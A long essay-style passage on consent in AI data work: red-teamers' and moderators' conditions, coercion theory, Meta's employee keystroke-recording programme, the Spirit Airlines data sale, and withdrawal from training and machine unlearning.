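Confidentiality agreements make the harm harder to measure, though developers have a good reason to keep unrepaired weaknesses in their models secret. Pendse and colleagues suggest that the agreements may not cover workers' feelings about the job, so red-teamers at different companies could discuss those with each other. Few workers would want to test this alone. McKee (2023) points out in *Human Participants in AI Research* that even an agreement that permits people to report harm may deter them from doing so, because the legal language makes them fear being sued or losing their pay.

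Five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria had worked for Sama and Teleperformance, outsourcing firms whose clients include Meta. They requested their files under the GDPR, which gives people the right to see their own data. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies returned employment documents for four of them and confidentiality agreements for two.

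One worker had a contract as a Swahili customer service representative and was told when hired that the job was only translation. The work included moderating content and training new staff, and exposed the worker to potentially traumatic material. The only document that described a moderator's tasks referred to helping "our community" but never used the words "content moderation" or mentioned disturbing material. The confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, lasted five years after the worker left, and let Sama seek court orders against anyone who broke them. One worker's contract renewals shrank from a year to a week.

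Five people are too few to represent a sector, and Tighanimine and colleagues claim only to show that the method works. But the documents still matter, because the Code requires hazards to be disclosed and the employers' paperwork left out the main hazard.

### Research subjects, workers or both?

If paid red-teamers and data workers are research subjects, an ethics board may have to review how researchers obtained their consent. Universities disagree about whether they are. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) cites a count of 703 papers on language processing that used crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay. Only 14 mentioned review by an ethics board (IRB) or an exemption from it.

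Kaushik and colleagues start from the Common Rule, which defines a human subject as someone *about whom* a researcher obtains information. A worker who marks the verbs in a sentence provides information about the sentence, not about herself. If researchers pay two groups of workers differently to see which writes better questions, they obtain information about the workers, who are therefore subjects.

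They support the first half of this by comparing crowdworkers with researchers, who often label small datasets themselves. Nobody thinks those researchers are experimenting on themselves, and the same task should have the same status when a crowdworker does it. The crowdworker is therefore acting as an assistant to the research team. Otherwise, every laboratory assistant who gave a colleague a measurement would be a research subject too.

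A red-teamer can easily be both a worker and a research subject. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early study in which Anthropic paid about 300 crowdworkers to provoke its models into harmful answers. The conversations were meant to test the models, but the researchers also analysed how much individual workers differed in skill and surveyed some of them about their feelings, which made those workers subjects in the ordinary sense. Anthropic then published the conversations with a number for each worker, so anyone can study what a particular worker typed.

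Kaushik and colleagues consider this kind of release a loophole. One team collects data from workers and publishes it without names, and another team uses it to study the workers. Each study may then go ahead without review, although a single team doing both would have needed it. Kaushik and colleagues propose extending the Common Rule's definition to researchers who *release* such information.

The distinction between data from workers and data about them works well for tasks like marking verbs, but it fits the Code badly. If a doctor infected a prisoner only to produce parasites for use on other people, and learned nothing about the prisoner, the prisoner would need no less protection. The Nuremberg judges cared about what the doctors did to people, and a red-teamer can have nightmares whatever the data is about. Kaushik and colleagues accept that people who are not subjects can be harmed,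 but would leave their protection to employment and workplace safety rules. McKee would rather bring crowdworkers under research ethics.

Research ethics may offer paid red-teamers and data workers little in practice. McKee used a language model to check papers from two leading AI conferences and found that only about 18 percent of those with original data from people reported obtaining consent. Employment law is better suited to this work, provided it covers the workers, but freelancers often have no right to a minimum wage or to compensation for injury.

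### Threats, offers and need

Suppose a woman rates chatbot answers for $2 each. An answer takes her eight minutes, so she earns $15 an hour. She sees a warning that the next one describes the abuse of a child. She can skip it, but then she doesn't get the $2. She has also heard that people who skip too often lose their accounts, though the platform has never said so. She needs the money, so she reads the answer.

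#### Is she under threat?

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer developed a test for coercion in his book *Coercion* (1987). A threat leaves a person worse off than some baseline if she refuses, whereas an offer leaves her no worse off if she refuses and better off if she accepts. Wertheimer sets the baseline by what she has a right to. A proposal is coercive only if it is wrong and leaves her no reasonable alternative. A surgeon who tells a patient to choose between amputation and death does not coerce her, because the surgeon is not threatening to take away anything she has a right to.

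The lost $2 is not a threat on this test, since the woman has no right to a fee for an answer she did not rate. The penalty to her account is harder to judge. If the platform invites her to skip for her own protection and then punishes her for skipping, it takes back something it promised, and that is a threat. A clause letting the platform close any account at any time would not settle what she is owed, because Wertheimer's baseline is moral. It seems wrong to offer people a safety measure and then penalise them for using it, even if the terms allow it.

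The rumour matters more than the fee. Suppose she thinks each skip carries a one in a hundred chance of losing her account, and that she would need ten weeks to replace the income. At $435 a week, the expected cost of each skip is $43.50, more than twenty times the fee. The platform could remove nearly all of that cost by promising not to count skips against workers and keeping the promise.

#### What prisoners teach

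Research on prisoners raised the same problem earlier. In 1943 and 1944, American government doctors exposed 241 prisoners at Terre Haute, Indiana, to gonorrhoea. The men agreed after hearing what would happen. Each received $100, a certificate and a letter of commendation to the parole board. In the malaria experiments at Stateville, Illinois, which Ivy defended at Nuremberg, prisoners could hope for shorter sentences.

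Under Wertheimer's test, these were offers, because a man who refused served the sentence he already had. American regulators still found such offers unacceptable. The federal rules on prisoner research bar parole boards from considering participation. They also require that the advantages of taking part, compared with ordinary prison life, not be so great that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks.

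That second rule is also useful outside prisons. A hot meal would not tempt most people into a risky experiment, but it might tempt someone who is hungry. Similarly, the same $2 is trivial to the rater with a salary but is part of the rent for the woman in the example.

#### Too much money, or too little?

A payment of $2 is too small to be an undue inducement, an excessive reward of the kind review boards worry about. If the platform paid $20 for disturbing items, a review board might become more concerned, even though the woman would be better off and could afford to skip more of them. The worry about large payments makes sense if the task is too dangerous for anyone to do, but then the answer is to remove the danger.

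Wertheimer's work on exploitation fits her case better. He argued that one person can exploit another by taking unfair advantage, even in a deal that both enter freely and that leaves both better off. So the woman's consent may be valid and her pay still unfair. The remedy is then better pay rather than a ban, which would leave her with nothing. Prisoners at Holmesburg in Philadelphia, where a dermatologist ran experiments from 1951 to 1974, seem to have thought similarly. The pay attracted them, and they were angry when two participants testified before Congress.

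#### Structural coercion

Jill Fisher, an American social scientist, has studied people who take part in drug trials. In the first trials on humans, healthy volunteers take new drugs for money, and many of them are poor and go from one trial to the next for income. Fisher argues that the consent procedure covers only the dealings between the researcher and the volunteer, while the real pressure comes from unemployment, debt or a lack of health insurance. She calls this structural coercion, because people's circumstances push them into research even though no individual threatens them.

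On Fisher's view, the woman is under pressure before she sees the button. Wertheimer would answer that the word "coercion" is misleading if nobody coerces her, and that calling her consent invalid would take away her best option. Their disagreement is partly about a word, but it also matches the broad and narrow readings of the Code's phrase "so situated". Only the broad reading covers Fisher's volunteers, since nobody has wronged them.

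Treating need as mere background has a weakness, however. The platform did not set the woman's rent, but it chose to pay by the task and to leave the rule about skipping unclear. These choices make her need more useful to the platform, and the platform could change them without ending poverty. Drug trials again offer a precedent, since American regulators advise that payment should build up as a trial goes on, so that volunteers who leave early keep what they have earned. By the same logic, a rater who opens an item, reads half of it and stops should be paid something for her time.

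### What happened when people did refuse

The Anthropic study came fairly close to this arrangement for some of its workers. A smaller group, hired through the freelance site Upwork, reviewed finished conversations and could preview and skip any of them. These reviewers earned at least $20 an hour, so they lost no fee by skipping. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote attacks for $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations. They could choose their own topics and avoid any that upset them, but they earned nothing until they had finished a set. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the platform's features limited how the researchers could pay workers.

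The instructions told workers to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", explained that the data would serve research, and warned that Anthropic might publish the conversations without names. The study's ethics review was informal and internal. Asked in a standard questionnaire whether workers could later revoke their consent, the researchers answered only that people could contact them by email or Slack.

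The researchers also surveyed the reviewers' feelings on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "ashamed" and 1.73 for "attentive", and several people wrote that they enjoyed the work. These results are reassuring about those reviewers, but they come from 49 responses by 15 people. Anyone who had found the reviewing unbearable and left was unlikely to answer, and those who remained had a reason to report positive feelings if they wanted more work at $20 an hour. The researchers did not report a similar survey of the people who wrote the attacks.

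One worker's successful refusal can make things worse for another. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teams, includes one red-teamer's account of testing a model for pornographic output. Men who said they were uncomfortable moved to other work or left the team. Managers regarded women as more "stable" and less likely to quit, and the women gradually took over the task. The men who objected avoided the most unpleasant work, but it passed to the people whom managers expected to put up with it. Individual consent forms would not have revealed this pattern.

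In Kenya, content moderators have taken their complaints to court. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university teacher who moderated Facebook posts for Sama and, within weeks, was seeing his friends' faces in the shadows. Tighanimine and colleagues recount that Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator who demanded better conditions, faced reprisals from Sama, Meta and another contractor. According to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, thirty former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings, or roughly $28 million. One of them accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who did not comply, which, if true, is coercion even under the narrowest definition.

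These are allegations, and the moderators' legal fight is also about who would be responsible for them. According to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026), the fight is testing whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for the workers' welfare because it never formally employed them. The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, argues that outsourcing leaves workers seeking redress from a contractor, unable to hold the company that benefits accountable.

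### Isn't this just a job?

Paramedics, police investigators and sewer workers all take money for work that most people would refuse, and no ethics committee approves their contracts. Almost everyone works because they need the pay, so if that need made consent invalid, hardly any employment contract would be valid. Data workers would be the first to suffer if developers stopped hiring them. Many data workers, like Katya, enjoy their work.

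The reply is right that needing money does not by itself invalidate consent, but this proves less about data work than it seems to. A paramedic knows what the job involves before taking it, can describe a bad shift to colleagues, and is normally entitled to sick pay or compensation if the work makes her ill. She can also step back from one terrible scene without losing her licence. The raters and moderators described here often lack some or all of these protections, which they should have if their work is ordinary employment.

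The Code also makes consent depend on knowing the hazards beforehand, so the Kenyan contracts would fail even if the wages were generous. Point 4 requires the experimenter to avoid unnecessary "mental suffering" as well as physical injury. Point 9 allows a person to stop if they feel unable to continue, which suits a rater facing a disturbing item better than an employee's usual freedom to resign. Because the duty to check consent is personal, a company in Meta's position could not leave it to a contractor.

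The Code's omissions matter just as much to these workers. It sets no wage and would allow a well-informed volunteer to work for nothing. Point 7 requires preparations to prevent injury but no compensation afterwards. The ten points do not cover confidentiality agreements, notice before dismissal, or the right to bargain as a group. A union might make someone on $15 an hour freer to refuse than a better consent form would. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. For red-teamers, Pendse and colleagues propose a body like the American actors' union, which could negotiate time to recover after disturbing work and help freelancers get health cover.

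Paying for refusals would not be expensive. A platform could pay raters by the hour, as Anthropic did with its reviewers, or pay the usual fee for a limited number of skipped items. If raters skipped one item in ten with pay, the developer would pay about a tenth more for the same number of ratings.

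## Can employees refuse when their work becomes training data?

In the United States, employees can usually refuse only by leaving their jobs. Raters and red-teamers know they are paid to improve a model, even if nobody tells them which one. An engineer or a flight attendant was hired to do something else, and her employer may decide years later to use her emails or keystrokes as training data. She cannot skip an item, as a rater can, because her ordinary work produces the data. She also usually gets no extra pay for it.

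Developers want this material because they are building agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, and public text contains few examples of someone working through a spreadsheet or a badly designed form. They also look for it outside their own offices. RTÉ mentions a report that OpenAI, through the company Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real files from past and current jobs, including slide decks, spreadsheets and code. A contractor can consent for herself, but not for the colleagues who probably helped make those files.

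### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

On 21 April 2026, Meta told its American staff that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional snapshots of their screens. Meta said the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), would give its models examples of people doing ordinary computer tasks that the models struggled with, such as choosing from dropdown menus (Reuters, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). A spokesman promised that Meta would use the recordings only for training and not to assess anyone's performance.

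Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described the longer-term aim as a company in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. When an employee asked about opting out, he replied that there was no way to do so on a work laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. He also advised people who were worried about their personal email not to check it at work. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10 percent of its workforce, about 8,000 people.

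heise's *After protests* reports that some employees repeatedly ignored the software's required consent prompt and that others found ways to disable the software. Their employer had already told them they could not refuse, so clicking "agree" could show only that they had seen the prompt.

Opposition grew in May. To Vima describes flyers that appeared on vending machines and in bathrooms about a week before the layoffs, asking whether staff wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory". The flyers advertised a petition against collecting such data from employees, contractors or interns. The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* called the programme coercive and non-consensual, and alleged that executives had been allowed to opt out. If the allegation is true, Meta was able to allow exceptions and gave them to the people who already had the most power to refuse.

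The petition had more than 1,500 signatures by early June (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). On 2 June, Meta offered two concessions (Paul, 2026, *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*). Employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, after which it resumed automatically, and they could apply for an exemption. Meta offered no general opt-out. The exemptions were for particular groups, such as remote workers with slow connections and people who handled sensitive material (People Matters, *Meta adds 30-minute pause option to employee tracking programme after backlash*).

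The company also assured staff that only a few engineers could see the raw data. On 18 June, it discovered that this was wrong. Ticong (2026) recounts in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* that databases of recorded material had been open to anyone in the company, and that the first repair, made within four hours, failed. Paul and Singh describe internal documents that listed private conversations and performance data among the exposed records. Meta paused the programme on 22 June, saying it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

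In mid-September the programme was still suspended, the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the recording resumed. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) adds that Meta has not explained whether it trained any models on the data it had already collected. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), an explainer dated 28 October, found no later change.

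### How much choice did each version leave?

Meta was collecting data from its staff, not testing anything on them, so "experiment" is a loose term for the programme. Still, the Code fits it better than it fits training on chats, because Meta knew who the subjects were, the recording went on over time, and someone could have stopped it at any moment.

| Version | What an employee could do | "So situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice" | Point 9 (liberty to end it) |
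|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Accept the recording or leave Meta | Fails | Fails |
| June 2026 | Pause for 30 minutes, or apply for an exemption | Fails for most staff | Partly met: staff could interrupt the recording but not end it |
| Suspended since 22 June | Nothing, because Meta has stopped | No new choice to make | Recording ended, but by Meta's decision |
| Optional, if it returns | Decline | Depends on what refusing costs | Met if staff can also leave later |

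The April version fails even on the narrow reading of "so situated", under which consent is defective only if somebody wrongs the subject. While deciding whom to dismiss, Meta imposed a new condition on people who already depended on their salaries, which is a fair example of what the judges called overreaching. Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* also expresses doubt that staff can really consent while their employer is cutting a tenth of its workforce.

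The June pause is a strange form of withdrawal. An employee who pressed the button every half-hour, sixteen times in an eight-hour day, might have avoided the recording altogether, but withdrawing under Point 9 should not require such persistence. The exemptions have a different flaw, because someone at Meta decided whether an employee's reason was good enough, while Point 9 leaves that judgement to the subject.

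An optional programme would be much better, but employees would still wonder whether their managers noticed who had declined. In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it had used keystroke and activity-monitoring data, among other things, to decide whom to lay off. Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). The allegation is unproven, and it does not establish that any MCI recording reached the people choosing whom to dismiss. But even employees who doubt it could think that volunteering would be safer. The Declaration of Helsinki's rule for dependent relationships would help. Someone outside the chain of command could ask for consent and keep managers from learning who had refused.

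Making Meta's programme optional for American staff would not give a choice to the people who write to them. Ticong notes that the tool could capture emails and direct messages sent to these employees, including those from colleagues abroad. Meta had excluded its European employees from the programme, but a message from Dublin to California could still end up in the recordings.

### Spirit Airlines

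Employees who have lost their jobs may have even less say over their data than current employees. The American airline Spirit shut down in May 2026, and in its bankruptcy it proposed to sell its data for $10 million to Google, which planned to train AI models on it. The dataset includes an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams chat messages, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026).

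The sale agreement stated that Google was not seeking personal data, but the agreement's privacy terms covered only consumers. *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), by two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), criticises the omission of workers. The flight attendants' union objected in August, and Hong's (2026) report on the dispute, *'Adding insult to injury'*, takes its title from the union's complaint. EPIC and the law professor Seema Patel filed a brief against the sale, which 121 federal lawmakers also criticised.

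Google then agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary and safety records, and identification documents. It also agreed to remove identifying details from the rest, to let an independent assessor chosen with the union check the result, and not to try to identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and so did other unions, according to Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google*. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, finding that the procedures complied with data protection law.

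These protections are substantial, and the former employees would not have had them without the union's involvement, but they protect only privacy. None of the reported terms lets a former employee keep her own messages out of the sale, so the workers never got the decision that Point 1 requires. Removing identities from half a billion chat messages is also as hard as removing them from chatbot conversations. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to connect the data points once people copy, license or breach a dataset.

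The union's influence came from the court case. Spirit no longer needed its staff to work, so they could not threaten to leave, and a single flight attendant would have struggled to delay a $10 million sale. Office staff with no union probably wrote many of the emails, and they had no one representing them.

### A European answer and a Texan one

In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board reasons that because employees depend on their employers, they are unlikely to be able to refuse consent without fearing or suffering a penalty. It concludes that consent should not be the legal ground for most uses of employees' data.

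The Board allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. Its example is a film crew that wants to film in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background, and gives anyone who objects an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves. An optional version of Meta's programme would also need to let employees refuse without adverse consequences.

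The presumption that employees cannot consent does not give them a veto, because an employer may rely on legitimate interests instead, as developers do when they train on Europeans' chats. This would be difficult for a programme like Meta's. A company that wants examples of people using dropdown menus can pay volunteers to demonstrate them, so recording everyone seems unnecessary. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, told Reuters that the programme would probably violate the GDPR. German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

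*Bridges v. Houston Methodist Hospital* (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A Texas hospital had required its staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19 or lose their jobs, and 117 employees sued. They argued, among other things, that the requirement violated the Nuremberg Code because they regarded the vaccines as experimental. Lynn Hughes, a federal judge in Houston, dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal the following year.

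Texas law generally lets employers dismiss staff at will, with an exception for workers who refuse to commit a crime. Hughes found that the exception did not apply because getting vaccinated is not a crime. He also found that the requirement was not coercion, since the lead plaintiff, a nurse named Jennifer Bridges, was free to refuse, in which case "she will simply need to work somewhere else". He compared the rule to other instructions that employees must follow to keep their jobs, such as an earlier start time. He held that the Code did not apply because the hospital was a private employer, not a government, and was not running a trial on its staff. He called the comparison with the concentration camps "reprehensible".

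If an American employer may insist on an injection, it can presumably insist on recording what employees do on its laptops. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that no federal law limits the surveillance of workers and that state laws require at most that employers inform them. An employer could also argue that it owns the computer and most of what its staff produce on it. This is usually true of documents, but not of an employee's medical details.

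The case is weaker as an argument about what employers *ought* to do. The hospital's rule protected patients, and keeping patients safe is a large part of a nurse's job. Recording an accountant's keystrokes to train a model to do accounts has no such connection to the work she agreed to do, and may eventually lead to her losing her job. Hughes's comparison with an earlier start time fits the hospital's rule better than Meta's.

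Only one of his two reasons for rejecting the Code is sound. It does not matter that the hospital is private, because the Code does not exempt companies. But he was right that giving staff an authorised vaccine is not research on them, and by the same logic most workplace recording falls outside the Code too. This still leaves open whether employees agree freely when refusing would mean losing their salary.

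The European Board and the Texan judge both accept that an employee who refuses may suffer for it. Hughes treats that risk as part of an ordinary bargain, while the Board treats it as the reason not to trust the employee's agreement. The Board's view is closer to the broad reading of "so situated", and it is the more plausible account of consent. If an employee agrees to be recorded because she has a mortgage to pay, her agreement is very little evidence that she doesn't mind.

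### Laws and union agreements in place of consent

If an employee's consent means so little, legislators can instead regulate what the employer does. The Meta petition cites California privacy law, which gives employees the right to know what data their employer collects, request its correction or deletion, and limit its use. These rights help after collection has begun, but they do not include a right to refuse it.

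House Bill 1672, introduced in Washington State in 2025, would go further by restricting electronic monitoring to particular purposes and requiring employers to give workers written notice of it. It did not pass that year. Limiting the purposes would help employees who are afraid to refuse, because they would not have to object. If AI training were not a permitted purpose, a programme like Meta's April version would be illegal no matter how many people had clicked "agree". But a flat ban would also prevent willing staff from selling their recordings for a fair price.

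Unions can bargain over that price and the conditions. Experts quoted by Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* saw the Spirit dispute as a chance for unions to influence privacy standards early. Some countries give employees a collective say by law. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which the staff elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The main advantage of a works council over an individual is that it can refuse without exposing any one employee to her manager's displeasure.

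However, a collective agreement also binds people who voted against it, while the Code leaves the decision to each subject. A union could accept recording in return for higher pay, and a member who hated being recorded still could not refuse. The 2023 contract between the American actors' union and the film studios combines collective and individual consent. The union negotiated minimum terms for digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face or voice, but a studio must still get the individual performer's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of how it intends to use the replica. An office employer could do the same by negotiating a ban on using recordings in performance reviews or layoffs and letting each employee choose whether to be recorded at all.

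## What can withdrawal mean once data has trained a model?

An employee who agrees to let her company record her work may change her mind a year later, after a model has learned from the recordings. A chatbot user or a research volunteer can be in the same position. "Withdrawal" can then mean any of four requests, some much harder to grant than others.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for advice on his divorce all spring, with training switched on, and regrets it in the autumn. He may want:

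- no further collection, so that the company gathers nothing new about him;
- no further use of the conversations it already holds;
- deletion of the stored record;
- removal of the conversations' influence on the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic will do much of what he wants with the stored conversations, but neither offers to remove what a finished model has learned from them.

### What two developers offer

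Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* contains most of the answers for Claude. OpenAI spreads its answers for ChatGPT over several help pages.

| What the man wants | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No further collection | Stop using it, or use Temporary Chat, which OpenAI does not train on but may keep for 30 days | Stop using it, or use Incognito chats, which Anthropic does not train on |
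| No further use | Opting out covers new conversations | Opting out covers old and new chats, for future training |
| Deletion of the record | Within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already separated the chat from the account or needs it for security or legal reasons | Within 30 days, except chats flagged for breaking the rules (up to two years) and feedback (five years) |
| Removal from the model | Not offered | Not offered; chats stay in trained models and in training runs already under way |

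If he turns training off in the autumn, Anthropic will leave his spring chats out of its next model. But OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations, so to keep his spring chats out of training he would also need to delete them.

Deleting them may not be enough either. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (August 2026) links the exception for separated chats to users who allow training. The company may therefore keep the conversations already prepared for training, which are the ones he most wants back. Once they no longer carry his account details, OpenAI can reasonably reply that it cannot tell which ones are his, although he may have typed his wife's name and their address into them.

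*Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a request form, the closest thing OpenAI has to removal from the model. Anyone can use it to ask OpenAI to stop particular personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. The applicant supplies links to chats where the information appeared, detailed reasons and proof of identity, and OpenAI weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest. This process suits someone whose old scandal ChatGPT keeps repeating. The divorced man would first have to find ChatGPT repeating his chats. Even if he did, OpenAI promises only to change what ChatGPT shows, not to change the model's weights.

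### Biobanks met the problem first

Medical researchers ran into the same difficulty with biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for studies that nobody has designed yet. Point 9 of the Code lets a subject end an experiment that has become unbearable, but a biobank donor gives blood once and never meets the researchers, so the donor has no procedure to stop. Melham and colleagues conclude that withdrawing from a biobank can only mean forbidding future use of material it has already collected.

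For a while, the rules gave people more control over their samples and data. In 2003 UNESCO declared that researchers should deal with a person's genetic data and samples as that person wished, and the international guidelines of that period gave people the right to have stored material destroyed. By 2009 the body that issued those guidelines had partly retreated. It still required epidemiologists to stop collecting data from anyone who withdrew, but it let them refuse to remove stored samples or data if they had made this clear at the outset. Melham and colleagues suspect that the right to withdraw had already peaked.

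Biobanks responded by offering degrees of withdrawal. When Melham and colleagues reviewed their policies, UK Biobank let participants choose among three:

- "no further contact", under which it stopped writing to them but went on using their samples and updating their medical records;
- "no further access", under which it also stopped collecting new records;
- "no further use", under which it destroyed the samples and gave researchers nothing more.

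Even "no further use" did not cover analyses that researchers had already done. UK Biobank also warned that it might not be able to trace every remnant of a sample, and that it would keep some information for audits. HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, deleted data and destroyed samples on request but let ongoing projects keep their de-identified copies, so that research partners could rely on them. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, on health databases and biobanks, likewise limits withdrawal to future use.

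Drug trials are stricter still. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2008, data collected before a participant withdraws must stay in the trial's database. Researchers may ask whether the participant will agree to follow-up, but if the participant refuses, they must stop consulting that person's medical records for the study. The data must be kept because people often leave a trial when the drug is making them ill or not helping them, so deleting their data would make the drug look safer and more effective than it is.

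#### Does AI repeat the problem?

Withdrawal from AI training is largely subject to the same limit as withdrawal from a biobank. A biobank cannot take one woman's cholesterol reading out of an average that researchers have published, and a developer cannot easily take one conversation out of a model's weights. Anthropic's rule for trained models is almost the same as HUNT's rule for ongoing projects. If that limit is acceptable for blood samples, it is hard to see why it would be unacceptable for chats.

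But the reason for the drug regulator's rule does not apply to AI training, because leaving one man's divorce out of a training set would not mislead anyone about whether a medicine works. Developers keep trained models because replacing them is expensive. That is a reasonable justification but a weaker one, and it weakens further as replacement gets cheaper.

A published average also cannot reveal anyone's cholesterol, but a language model can sometimes reproduce its training data word for word. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to the model behind ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* compares the model to a teacher who has studied a subject and can explain it without reproducing the original materials. OpenAI is right that a model contains no file of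 sentences, but it also removes duplicate text from its training data to reduce the risk of repetition, which would be unnecessary if the comparison were exact. A conversation that a model has memorised therefore differs from the data in a finished medical study, because the model can go on disclosing it for as long as people use it.

Biobanks also give people better warning. UK Biobank explained the limits of withdrawal in the leaflet it sent with the invitation, before anyone gave blood. In the main text of its 2025 announcement, Anthropic promised not to use deleted chats for future training, but did not say that deleting them would leave already trained models unchanged. Anthropic states this clearly on its help page, but users need to know it when they decide whether to leave the training switch on.

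A right to withdraw also helps only people who remember they have it. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025) gives the example of a healthy 25-year-old who donates a sample and lets a biobank follow their health records indefinitely. Years later the records may describe a mental illness or domestic violence, and few donors will recall having agreed. The paper argues that American law should limit such access to a fixed period, such as five years, and suggests that biobanks periodically ask for consent again. A chatbot developer could cheaply send its users a yearly reminder with a link to the training setting.

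### Why a model is hard to edit

Training on the man's chats changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts. The next piece of text changes the same weights again, by amounts that depend on the earlier changes. No single weight stores the information about the divorce. An engineer can't remove the chats' influence simply by subtracting the changes they made, because every later change would have been slightly different without them.

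"Unlearning" means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The only certain way to do this is full retraining, in which the developer deletes the data and trains the model again from the beginning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and no developer will spend that much to remove data about one person's divorce.

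#### Retraining by shards

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method that takes less computation than full retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer splits the training data into parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. The system combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. Each person's data affects only one model, so the developer can honour a deletion by retraining that model alone.

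With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining 5 percent of the system, but the saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Suppose 20 people ask for deletion and each person's data is in one randomly chosen shard. The chance that a given shard contains none of their data is (19/20)²⁰, or about 36 percent. The developer therefore has to retrain about 13 shards on average, or 64 percent of the system. With 100 requests, the figure is over 99 percent.

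Real request volumes are far larger. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, or roughly 2,050 a day. The company completed about 98 percent of the requests at least in part. If each requester had data in one randomly chosen shard, a single day's requests would affect about 87 percent of the shards in a system with a thousand.

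Bourtoule and colleagues propose two further ways to reduce retraining. They divide each shard into slices, add the slices one at a time and save a copy of the model before each, so deleting data from the last slice means repeating only the last step. They also suggest grouping the data of people who are likely to ask for deletion, so that most retraining happens in a few shards. On two fairly simple datasets, their method was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining. On a harder image task, where they started from a model already trained on other data, it was only 1.36 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy.

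Shards are a poor fit for large language models, which owe much of their ability to training on enormous amounts of text together. Twenty models each trained on a twentieth of the text would be worse than one trained on all of it, and running all twenty for every answer would take far more computing. Saving a copy is more promising. Developers train a model in stages, with a long first stage on general text and shorter ones afterwards. If a developer used chats only in the later stages and saved a copy of the model before those stages began, it could drop the deleted chats and repeat only those stages. OpenAI writes that it may use different types of information at different stages, but doesn't specify where it uses chats.

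A developer can also wait until it retires the models trained on the deleted data. The big companies release new models every few months, and if they train each new one without the data users have deleted, the man's chats will disappear from the product along with the older models. But OpenAI also trains models on text that its models have generated, so a little of what an old model learned may pass to its successor. Still, a developer could easily tell users the date by which it will have retired every model trained on their data, and that would be a more useful promise than deletion "within 30 days".

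### Does approximate unlearning remove information or hide it?

Approximate methods adjust the finished model without retraining it from scratch. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, making the model less likely to produce it. Because this tends to damage the model's other abilities, researchers usually also train it on material it should keep. Other methods train the model to give a harmless answer or to say that it does not know. All of them need far less computation than retraining, and their results can look convincing in ordinary use.

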